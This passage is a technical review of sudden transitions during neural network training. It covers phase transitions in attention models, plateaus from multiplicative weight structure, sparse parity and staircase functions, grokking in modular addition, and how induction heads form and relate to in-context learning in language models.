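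Cui and colleagues found good agreement between their formulas and gradient descent at d = 1,000, but they had to start the weights close to the minimum they wanted to reach. For the semantic minimum, they started at the teacher's own weights. From random starting weights, training reached either of these minima or got stuck in a different one. The transition is therefore a property of the loss landscape, and a training run with more than the critical amount of data might still end up attending by position.

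The positional solution also performs poorly. At ω = 0.3, a linear model that could use only positions did better than attention below α_c. Attention overtook it only once the data size had reached or passed α_c.

### A data threshold for gradient descent

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study a setting closer to actual training. Each input consists of d random numbers, and its label depends only on the input's position along a few hidden directions. Feature learning means finding those directions. They ask how many examples per dimension, δ = n/d, gradient descent needs to do this.

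The network learns easy directions within a few steps. Other directions are hard because the labels produce no average gradient towards them. For example, if the label is z², where z is the input's position along the hidden direction, then the inputs ξ and −ξ have the same label, so the label has no linear correlation with that direction. After any fixed number of gradient descent steps, the weights still have essentially no overlap with a hard direction, although the network has already begun to overfit the training data.

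The next stage of training depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector, with a negative value meaning that the loss curves downward. Most eigenvalues form a continuous band, the bulk, which contains no useful information about the hidden directions. If δ is above a threshold δ_NN, a negative eigenvalue separates from the bulk, and its eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions. Training can then escape downhill along this eigenvector. Below the threshold, no such eigenvector exists.

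For the z² task and a network with one neuron, Montanari and Wang predict a threshold of about 6.0 examples per dimension. In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs at each setting, gradient descent began to succeed at about that point. The best method known needs only 0.5 examples per dimension, a twelfth as many. A carefully chosen starting point cut the network's requirement about fivefold, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the random start.

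The threshold also links the amount of data to the timing of learning. In one run with d = 5,000 and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell first while the loss on unseen examples stayed near its starting value. Later the neuron turned towards the hidden direction and the gap between the two losses closed, as in grokking. Montanari and Wang's theory predicts a longer delay closer to the threshold, because the negative eigenvalue is then barely separated from the bulk. Power and colleagues saw a similarly steep dependence on data in their permutation task, although that task is very different from this model.

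Montanari and Wang prove that the Hessian changes at a sharp threshold. They also argue that, above this threshold, gradient descent learns the hard directions in a number of steps that grows with ln d, but they support this with a heuristic argument and simulations rather than a proof.

### How a learned direction separates from noise

A similar separation can occur in the weights themselves. Take a weight matrix W with N rows and D columns, and fill it with random numbers of variance σ²/D. The eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which are the squares of W's singular values, then lie in a band between

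σ²(1 − √r)²  and  σ²(1 + √r)²,  with r = N/D

This is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. For σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the band runs from 0.09 to 2.91.

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, studied what happens to this band during training. In their solvable case, a one-layer linear student learns from a teacher matrix W* with a single direction of strength 1, using unlimited data. Each step with learning rate ε gives

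W′ = (1 − ε)W + εW*

After t steps, the random part has shrunk by the factor a = (1 − ε)ᵗ and the teacher's part has grown to 1 − a. An eigenvalue leaves the band when (1 − a)² exceeds a²σ²√r, which happens at

t_c = −ln(1 + r^(1/4)σ) / ln(1 − ε)

With σ = 1 and r = 0.5, t_c is about 61 steps for ε = 0.01 and about 6 for ε = 0.1. Before t_c, the leading eigenvector is unrelated to the teacher's direction in the large-size limit, even though the weights already contain the teacher's component. After t_c, the alignment grows continuously from zero. Mathematicians call this the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. It is a true phase transition in infinitely large matrices, and simulations with N = 100 followed the predicted curves.

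The loss does not change abruptly at t_c. Like any linear network with a single weight matrix, this one has no plateaus, and by t_c the loss has already fallen by about 70% from its starting value. The spectrum can therefore change sharply without a plateau or sudden drop in the loss.

Park and colleagues extended the calculation to tanh and ReLU networks. The learning rates they derived for the first step still separated good from bad training after 75 steps. In real tasks the teacher's direction is unknown, so they compare the top eigenvectors of networks with different random starting weights. Agreement between them is evidence of a learned direction. They report the same behavior in deep networks trained on real datasets.

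With limited data, the separation may not last. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) finds that the eigenvalue can leave the bulk and later sink back into it as training continues, after which the teacher's direction cannot be recovered from the spectrum. The bulk in a trained network is also not pure noise. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) finds that removing the separated part of the attention weights could make a model collapse, but removing the bulk also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 6 to 13 points.

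### What the large-size limit assumes

The sharp thresholds found by Cui and colleagues and by Montanari and Wang appear when the input dimension and the number of examples go to infinity at a fixed ratio, while other quantities, such as sentence length and the number of hidden directions, stay fixed. The inputs are Gaussian and mostly lack the structure of text or images. Cui and colleagues also assume, without proof, that an algorithm used in their derivation converges.

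Montanari and Wang let the dimension d go to infinity before the training time. This makes the Hessian calculation exact, but it excludes the period, of order ln d steps, in which the network would learn the hard directions.

Cui and colleagues point out that such a limit has no tractable definition for the models studied in interpretability research. It is still useful for the solvable models because, they note, this kind of theory usually matches simulations closely even at moderate sizes.

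## Sparse parity, modular addition and multiplicative structure

The plateaus of two-layer linear networks come from a product of two weights. A product of more factors stalls for much longer and then rises more sharply. Many tasks also have a product built into them, because the right answer depends on several things and knowing only some of them helps little or not at all.

### How long a product takes to grow

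Suppose that a model's output is the product of N weights, the correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂⋯w_N)². Gradient descent changes each weight at a speed equal to the remaining error times the product of the other N − 1 weights. If all the weights start at the same small value, the error stays close to 1 during the early growth, and every weight w follows

dw/dt = w^(N−1)

For N = 2 this is exponential growth, and going from a starting value w₀ to 1 takes a time of ln(1/w₀). For N > 2 it takes

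t = (w₀^(2−N) − 1) / (N − 2)

| Number of factors | Time from 0.01 to 0.1 | Time from 0.01 to 1 | Time from 0.005 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 90 | 99 | 199 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 5,000 | 20,000 |

With four factors, the weights spend 99% of the time below 0.1. When they reach 0.1, the product is only 0.0001 and the loss has fallen by 0.02%. The remaining growth takes 50 more time units, or somewhat longer in the full equation, which slows down again as the product nears 1. Halving the starting size adds only 0.7 time units when N = 2, but it doubles the wait when N = 3 and quadruples it when N = 4.

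### Finding a few hidden bits among many

In the sparse parity task, each input is a list of n bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k bits matter. With 50 bits of which 3 matter, there are 19,600 possible sets, and checking every set against the data would take only about 25 examples to find the right one.

The task is hard for a learner that improves step by step, because a partly correct choice of bits predicts the label no better than a completely wrong one. If the hidden bits are 1, 2 and 3, the product of bits 1, 2 and 4 matches the label exactly half the time, as does the product of three irrelevant bits.

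In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on sparse parity, with inputs of 10 to 30 bits, of which 2 to 4 mattered. In their main experiments, every combination of settings had at least one learning rate at which 5 or more of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy. In almost all the architectures, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly, but in wide networks with polynomial activations it fell steadily from the start.

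The runs do not behave like a random search, although one could also produce a flat curve followed by sudden success. A random search is most likely to succeed on its first try, but in a million trials Barak and colleagues saw no successes near the start. Runs with the same starting weights finished at similar times even when they were trained on different data. Making the network wider did not speed up learning in proportion, although it should have if each hidden unit were another random try.

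Their explanation is that the gradient is slightly larger on the hidden bits from the first step. For a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1, the average gradient is larger on the hidden bits than on the others by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2). Noise moves every weight like a random walk, and the weights on the hidden bits also drift steadily in one direction. After t steps, a drift of β per step adds up to βt and noise of size σ per step adds up to about σ√t, so the drift exceeds the noise after roughly (σ/β)² steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is 900 steps for 30 bits with 3 hidden, and 27,000 steps with 4 hidden. The loss does not improve until the weights on the hidden bits have outgrown all the others.

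This signal is visible during the plateau. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its initial value, and they could clearly distinguish its growth from growth during training on noise. They call such a quantity a progress measure.

Their proof for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks covers only very large batches, of order n^k examples, where a single step is enough to identify the hidden bits. In their experiments, networks learned the task even with one example per step. They analysed the plateau itself in a network designed for the task, which splits the input into k blocks with one hidden bit in each, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. When all the weights start equal, those on the hidden bits follow dw/dt = w^(k−1), the equation above, and the other weights do not change on average.

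A hidden bit in a block of m bits becomes noticeable only when its weight reaches order √m. The share of the run left after the error first drops below 49% shrinks like 1/√m for k = 3 and like 1/m for k = 4, so with long inputs the plateau takes up almost the whole run. In Saad and Solla's student–teacher model, by contrast, the plateau lengthens only logarithmically with input size.

### Staircases

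The long wait disappears if the label also rewards partial answers. Compare two functions of d bits:

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃  and  g = x₁x₂x₃

The functions f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and g = x₁x₂x₃ depend on the same three bits, but f is far easier to learn by gradient descent. The term x₁ correlates directly with the label, so the network finds the first bit quickly. That leaves one unknown bit in x₁x₂, and once the network finds it, one in x₁x₂x₃. Researchers call a function like f a staircase. With g, the network must find all three bits at once from a much weaker signal.

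Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difference with a quantity they call the leap. Put the terms of the function in whatever order keeps the additions small, and count how many new variables each term brings in. The leap is the largest of these counts, so f has a leap of 1 and g a leap of 3. They conjecture that a network which sees one fresh example per step needs about

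d^(max(leap − 1, 1))

steps, up to logarithmic factors. For f that is d steps and for g it is d². With 1,000 bits, the estimates are a thousand steps and a million. Adding a single intermediate term can be enough to make a hard function easy: x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone would take about d³ steps, but x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ would take about d.

The staircase doesn't help a method with fixed features, such as a kernel method. Such a method needs at least on the order of d³ examples for both f and g, because both have degree 3. The network benefits from the staircase because it can change its features and build later ones on earlier ones.

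In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on 100-bit inputs, with a target made of four nested products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The loss dropped four times, once for each product. With d as the number of input bits, the network found the first bit in roughly d training steps, the next two groups of four in about d³ steps each, and the last group of five in about d⁴. Each plateau was a saddle, as in the linear networks, and lasted longer when the network had to find more new bits together.

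The general formula is still a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for Gaussian inputs and a particular family of functions, in a two-layer network trained one layer at a time with limits on the size of the weights. They showed the saddle-to-saddle sequence only for leaps that grow as training proceeds. The conjecture also excludes rare choices of coefficients, for which even a function with a leap of 1 can be slow to learn.

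Despite these limits, the results suggest that how abruptly a network learns an ability depends on the data as well as the ability. A network can learn the same three-bit product after one long plateau or as the last of three short steps, depending on whether learning the earlier steps reduces the loss on that data.

### Modular addition and the three phases of grokking

Sparse parity also produced grokking when Barak and colleagues trained their networks on a small fixed set of examples instead of fresh ones. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what happens before the late success on unseen examples. The paper studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step.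 The network soon fitted its training pairs perfectly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm that the trained network uses. It places each number on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For a frequency k, the angle for the number a is 2πka/113. The network computes the cosine and sine of the angles for a and b and combines them with the school identity

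cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

and its counterpart for the sine. It then scores each candidate answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

One frequency is not enough to clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of 55 + 71, which is 126 and therefore 13 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998. The network added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 21 scores only 1.4.

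Several tests support this account. A sum of cosines at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions through which the network reads off the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly.

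They used these interventions as progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, and measures how well the new algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed, and measures how well the network does without the new algorithm.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
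|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually switches from memorized answers to the addition algorithm, even on pairs it already gets right. The ordinary training and test losses don't show this switch for 8,000 epochs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), summarizing the study, explains that the network still fails on unseen pairs because the memorized solution adds noise to the output. The addition circuit needs smaller weights than the memorized solution, so weight decay eventually removes the memorized part, and the loss on unseen pairs falls.

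The networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization. With enough training data, they no longer learned unseen pairs later than seen ones, but both losses still dropped sharply after some time. The sharp drop and the delay therefore seem to have separate causes. The algorithm relies on products of waves in a and b, and a frequency is useful only when the network can encode its waves, multiply them and read out the result. Slow growth of such a product may explain the drop that remains with enough data, although Nanda and colleagues did not test this.

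*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes later work consistent with the role of weight decay. Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one that uses its weights more efficiently. From this they predicted, and then observed, that some networks lose the general solution after learning it and others generalize only partly. Liu and colleagues could induce or remove grokking by changing the size of the initial weights.

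### Combining shape, colour and size

An ability can also have a multiplicative structure itself. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to draw objects with a given shape, colour and size. The training images covered four of the eight possible combinations. The researchers then tested the models on the other four, including a small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two properties.

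Until about epoch 10 the models drew mostly red objects, because red was the majority colour in the training data. Around epoch 20 they began to produce blue in combinations one change away from a training example, and around epoch 40 they suddenly drew the small blue triangle. Okawa and colleagues scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right. Adding the three probabilities would have suggested smooth progress, and researchers dispute whether such jumps come from the metric. The product is a sensible choice here because a small red triangle is still wrong, even though its shape and size are right. The separate scores also show that the models learned colour more slowly than shape and size, which delayed the correct combination until late in training.

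To explain the sudden rise, Okawa and colleagues assume that a task needs n separate abilities, and that the model picks up each one with probability p at every step. The chance that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

The table gives the number of steps needed when p = 0.01.

| Abilities needed | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
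| 3 | 62 | 157 | 335 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |

A task that needs several abilities starts flat, and its halfway point moves later only slowly as more abilities are required. The climb from 10% to 90% gets longer, from 219 steps for one ability to 297 for ten. The formula explains why a combined ability arrives late and why its rise looks quick compared with the wait before it. A rise that is steep in absolute terms needs another cause, such as one missing ability that arrives quickly. Weights that multiply together behave differently, because the growth of each one speeds up the others.

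A test with photographs of faces only partly supported the order of learning. The model mostly learned combinations later if they were further from the training data, but it learned one unseen combination before the training ones. Okawa and colleagues attribute this exception to a gender imbalance in the photographs.

### Abilities that exist before prompts bring them out

A model may also be able to produce something before it does so on request. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked them for small blue ones. Early in training, the models drew something close to one of the training combinations instead. In some runs, ordinary requests began to work after about 8,000 steps, and in others they never did.

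The researchers tried two other ways of getting the image from the same checkpoints. One added the internal signal for a concept such as "blue" directly to the model's activity, and the other asked for a stronger blue than the one they wanted. Both worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, and neither worked before that. If the interventions had supplied the missing ability, they should have worked on earlier checkpoints too.

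The remaining delay seems to lie in the part of the model that processes the request. In runs that eventually responded to ordinary requests, Park, Okawa and colleagues copied that part from the final checkpoint into earlier ones. With this change, checkpoints could draw small blue circles from about the step at which the other two methods began to work.

The gap can be very long. In a model trained on photographs of faces, ordinary requests for a woman wearing a hat failed throughout 2 million training steps, but interventions on the model's internal activity produced such images from about step 500,000. In another experiment, half of the training descriptions of red triangles omitted the colour word. Exaggerated requests for blue triangles then succeeded after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary ones still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

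Park, Okawa and colleagues contrast this with grokking, in which the internal solution builds up gradually, because in their models even the hidden ability arrived suddenly. But they measured whether an intervention produced the right image, which is itself a test of behaviour. The internal solution could still have built up gradually, as it did in the parity networks.

### What a progress measure requires

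Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training state that helps predict how long success will take. They point out that this definition is easy to satisfy, since even the step count is a progress measure for a program that tries every possible set of bits in a fixed order. A useful progress measure has to track the mechanism by which the network learns, so researchers must first know or guess that mechanism.

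Nanda and colleagues could calculate the restricted loss for modular addition at epoch 3,000 only because they already knew which five frequencies the network would use at the end of training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically work out the finished mechanism and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. The modular addition analysis took a great deal of manual work for one small network on one task, and it gave no criterion for when the loss on unseen pairs would drop.

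According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that transformers trained on modular addition can learn either of two algorithms. A measure designed for one might therefore be misleading for a network learning the other, even though the task is the same.

The weight-movement measure for parity requires less prior knowledge, since researchers can calculate it during training without knowing which bits matter. But Barak and colleagues chose it because, in their theory, the early gradient points towards the hidden bits, and interpreting the curve also requires knowing how far the weights would move on pure noise. The interventions in the image models require the researcher to know which ability to look for and which internal signal represents it.

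## The formation of induction heads in language models

Researchers have traced at least one abrupt transition in ordinary language models to a specific internal mechanism called an induction head. It forms early in training and lets the model continue sequences that have already appeared in its input. This improves predictions on so much text that the change is visible in the total loss. Like the tasks in the previous section, an induction head has several parts that are of little use alone.

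### A circuit that continues repeated text

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again later. A model with an induction head gives a high probability to "Dursley" as the next word, even if that name never appeared in its training data.

An attention head computes a query and a key for each position in the text. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and copies information mainly from positions whose keys match. The induction circuit uses two heads in different layers (the example treats each word as one token):

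1. At the first "Dursley", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds the information that the preceding word was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the query of the induction head matches the position that carries this information. The head attends to "Dursley" and raises its probability as the next word.

The induction head must be in a later layer than the previous-token head because it uses that head's output, so a standard one-layer transformer cannot form the circuit. GPT-2 seems to have a variant in which the earlier head passes on the position of the first "Mrs" and the induction head attends to the next position.

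*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. During the second pass, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one in the first pass, and its output must make that token more likely. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on ordinary word statistics. The head's prefix-matching score is the share of its attention that goes to the correct token, averaged over the sequence.

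### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. The models had between 1 and 40 layers and up to 13 billion parameters. Some had only attention layers, while others also had MLPs, the layers of hidden neurons found in most language models.

The researchers measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, in geometric mean. More than 75% of the final difference appeared in this window, which for large models covers the first 1 or 2% of training.

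Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve had a small bump then, the only time in training when the loss began to fall faster. The models' predictions on a fixed set of 10,000 tokens also began to change in a different direction. One-layer models showed none of these changes and gained little in-context learning.

Changes in the loss on individual tokens also fit the copying rule. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which had appeared before. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

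The training schedule probably doesn't explain the transition. In the small models, the transition came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps with the first 1.5 billion, when the learning rate was gradually rising. But the one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump in the loss. Small models trained only on books also went through the transition.

### Moving and removing the heads

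Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make the circuit easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head can mix the key k of position j with the key of the position before it:

kⱼ ← σ(a) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(a)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here a is a trainable number and σ(a) lies between 0 and 1. When σ(a) is near 0, "Dursley" has nearly the same key as "Mrs", so a single layer can perform induction. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than they had without it.

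The researchers then removed attention heads one at a time from small trained models. In attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but the researchers considered this weaker evidence that the heads were its main source, because MLPs and attention layers can interact.

They had no such ablations for the full-scale models. In their largest model, they found heads that met the definition of an induction head and also did something more abstract. When the text contained the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the matching word in another language. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of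 its attention to earlier lines of the same category. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but not that they account for most in-context learning in large models.

The timing evidence for those models is also coarse. Olsson and colleagues had about 15 checkpoints of each, mostly at training steps that doubled each time. For all but the two largest models, checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is inside the window. Two changes that appear at roughly the same checkpoint might therefore be well separated in time.

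Even if induction heads formed at exactly the same time as in-context learning improved, both changes could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the transition may be when a model learns to use one layer's output in the next. Many mechanisms could then form at once, and induction heads might only be the easiest to recognize.

A model's in-context learning score, the difference between its loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, stays near 0.4 nats after induction heads form. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) warns against reading too much into this. The score was about the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Large models gain most of their advantage over small ones in the first ten tokens, so they reach the same difference from a lower starting loss, which is probably harder. New mechanisms could therefore appear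 later in training without changing the score.

### Several parts that must work together

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why the circuit forms abruptly. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on sequences that showed two handwritten characters, each with a label, to predict the label of one of them. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network had to read them from the context.

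The loss first stalled at about 0.69 nats, which is what a network gets by splitting its probability evenly between the two labels present. The loss then fell quickly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

To find out which parts caused the plateau, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. From the start of training, they held part of the network's internal activity at the values a finished circuit would produce and let the rest learn. The network had only one active head in its second layer.

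| Part supplied from the start | What the network still had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | The rest of the circuit | Similar plateau and drop |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
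| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The network learned copying smoothly in isolation, but the plateau returned when it had to learn copying and matching together. Singh and colleagues compare this to learning a product of three quantities, like the products of weights in the previous section.

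Their account also explains some changes in the transition's timing. Increasing the number of characters in the dataset made only matching harder to learn, and increasing the number of possible labels made only copying harder to learn. Either change delayed the transition.

The experiments also show that ablating one head at a time can underestimate what induction heads contribute. Of the eight active heads in the second layer, the strongest induction head reached about 98% accuracy alone, and the other seven together did about as well without it. Removing any one of those seven had almost no effect, although most could do much of the task by themselves.

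### Learning from the output backwards

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, describes the order in which the parts develop. The task gives the network N pairs of items and labels and asks for the label of one item. There are M possible labels, usually more than the context contains. Reddy reduces the network to three numbers:

- β₁ is the strength of attention to the previous token in the first layer.
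- α is the strength of matching in the second layer.
- ξ measures how well the output stage turns a retrieved label into the right answer.

The loss is then

ln(1 + (N − 1) · e^(−z) + (M − N) · e^(−z′))

with

z = ξ(e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N),  z′ = ξe^y / (e^y + 2N),  y = αe^(β₁) / (e^(β₁) + N)

All three numbers start at zero. In this formula, the gradient for α contains a factor of ξ, and the gradient for β₁ contains both ξ and α, so only ξ can grow at first. With 32 labels and 8 pairs, its growth takes the loss from ln 32, about 3.47, towards ln 8, about 2.08, as the model learns to choose among the eight labels in its context. Once ξ is large enough, α and β₁ grow quickly and the loss drops steeply.

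The slow phase prepares the output stage. The initial gradient for ξ is proportional to M − N, so it is zero if every possible label is always in the context. When Reddy trained networks under that condition, only two of six runs learned the circuit, and the other four settled into a worse solution. Guessing among the labels in the context thus plays a role similar to the lower steps of a staircase function.

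Reddy notes that full language models may not need this phase. Developers sometimes use the same weights to read tokens in and to predict them, which could align the output stage from the beginning.

### How context length delays the circuit

The chain of dependencies also affects how long formation takes. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a similar task. They proved that, when all weights start at zero, training can change them in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is. In their experiments, only three mattered by the end of training. These three correspond to Reddy's three numbers, and a network that could change only in these ways learned slightly faster than one that could change in all 19.

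Restricting the analysis to the three numbers, Muşat and colleagues proved that they always emerge in the same order:

1. The output stage emerges in a time proportional to N, the number of pairs in the context. Before training, attention returns an average of the whole context, so the right label makes up only about 1/N of the signal.
2. Matching emerges in a time proportional to N². It depends on what the untrained first layer retrieves, which is also weak, so its gradient is about 1/N².
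3. Attention to the previous token emerges last, soon after matching, because the other two parts now give it a strong gradient.

The total time therefore grows as N², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it when N is large. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) independently found a similar relationship in a task that requires a model to recall associations from its context. The length of the plateau grew as the 2.25 power of the number of pairs and the 0.79 power of the vocabulary size. By that fit, doubling the pairs makes the plateau about 4.8 times as long, and doubling the vocabulary makes it about 1.7 times as long. The vocabulary effect agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that more labels slow down copying.

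The proof makes the simplifying assumptions that the items and labels are all orthogonal to one another, that the network sees the whole data distribution at every step, and that the query always refers to the last pair. It also treats the input as a list of item-label pairs, unlike ordinary text. Muşat and colleagues suggest that the effective context in real text is shorter than the full context because words tend to recur in clusters.

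### Copying and few-shot learning

In-context learning has two common meanings. One is few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model applies the pattern to a new case. The other is the fall in loss as a text gets longer. Olsson and colleagues noted the difference and chose the second meaning because it does not depend on a particular choice of tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that few-shot learning depends mostly on attention heads that carry function vectors, rather than on induction heads. A function vector is a pattern of internal activity that represents a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to a model's activity can make the model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. To find the heads that carry these vectors, they gave models prompts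 with shuffled answers. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much more likely the model became to give the right answer.

They compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads on each measure. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. However, function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90 to 95% of all heads, so an experiment that removes induction heads can easily remove some function-vector heads too.

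To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this lowered few-shot accuracy by about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect, which may help explain why earlier studies of small models favoured induction heads.

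The pattern reversed under the loss measure of Olsson and colleagues. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected that measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

Other evidence suggests that induction heads play a larger role in in-context learning. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), Crosbie and Shutova found that removing a small share of induction heads reduced the benefit of in-context examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks. Yin and Steinhardt argue that such experiments did not control for heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads.

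Removing heads from a finished model cannot show whether they were needed earlier in training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model with 1 billion parameters while ignoring the loss on every token that it could have predicted by continuing a repeated pair of tokens. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. The table compares this model with one trained normally. The few-shot figures are averages over 34 tasks whose answers the model cannot simply copy, such as naming the capital of Egypt after examples from other countries.

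| Test | Ordinary training | Copying excluded from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Few-shot tasks, standard prompts, at the end | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Few-shot tasks, right answer never among the examples, at the end | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model, for which the researchers excluded the same number of tokens at random, still copied with 93.5% accuracy at step 5,000. The loss of copying therefore depended on which tokens they excluded, not how many. Because some tasks have few possible answers, standard prompts sometimes contain the right answer by chance, and a model can score points by copying it. When Şahin and colleagues kept the right answer out of the prompts, the model trained without copying did better than the ordinary one. The main comparison used one random seed for each kind of training.

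### What remains of the original claim

The sudden change in the loss measure did not appear when training gave no reward for copying. In the ordinary model, it also disappeared when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict. The original account of the bump therefore holds up well, because the bump appears when the model learns to copy, and repeated text is common enough for this to show in the total loss. The broader hypothesis, that the same heads account for most in-context learning in large models, has much weaker support if it includes few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues considered their evidence stronger for the moment of the transition than for the end of training.

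Two later studies also suggest that these heads mainly copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a built-in copying component, and the rest of the network formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) intervened on the 16 strongest induction heads of Pythia models. The models then reproduced combinations shown in the prompt less often, with the rate falling from 66% to 26% in one case and from 81% to 56% in another. Correct new combinations rose only from 3% to 7% and from 5% to 11%.

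Induction heads might help other heads to develop. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads became noticeable at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which then declined. The researchers saw no function-vector heads turn into induction heads, and they speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads were strong, but this analysis used only eight checkpoints per model.

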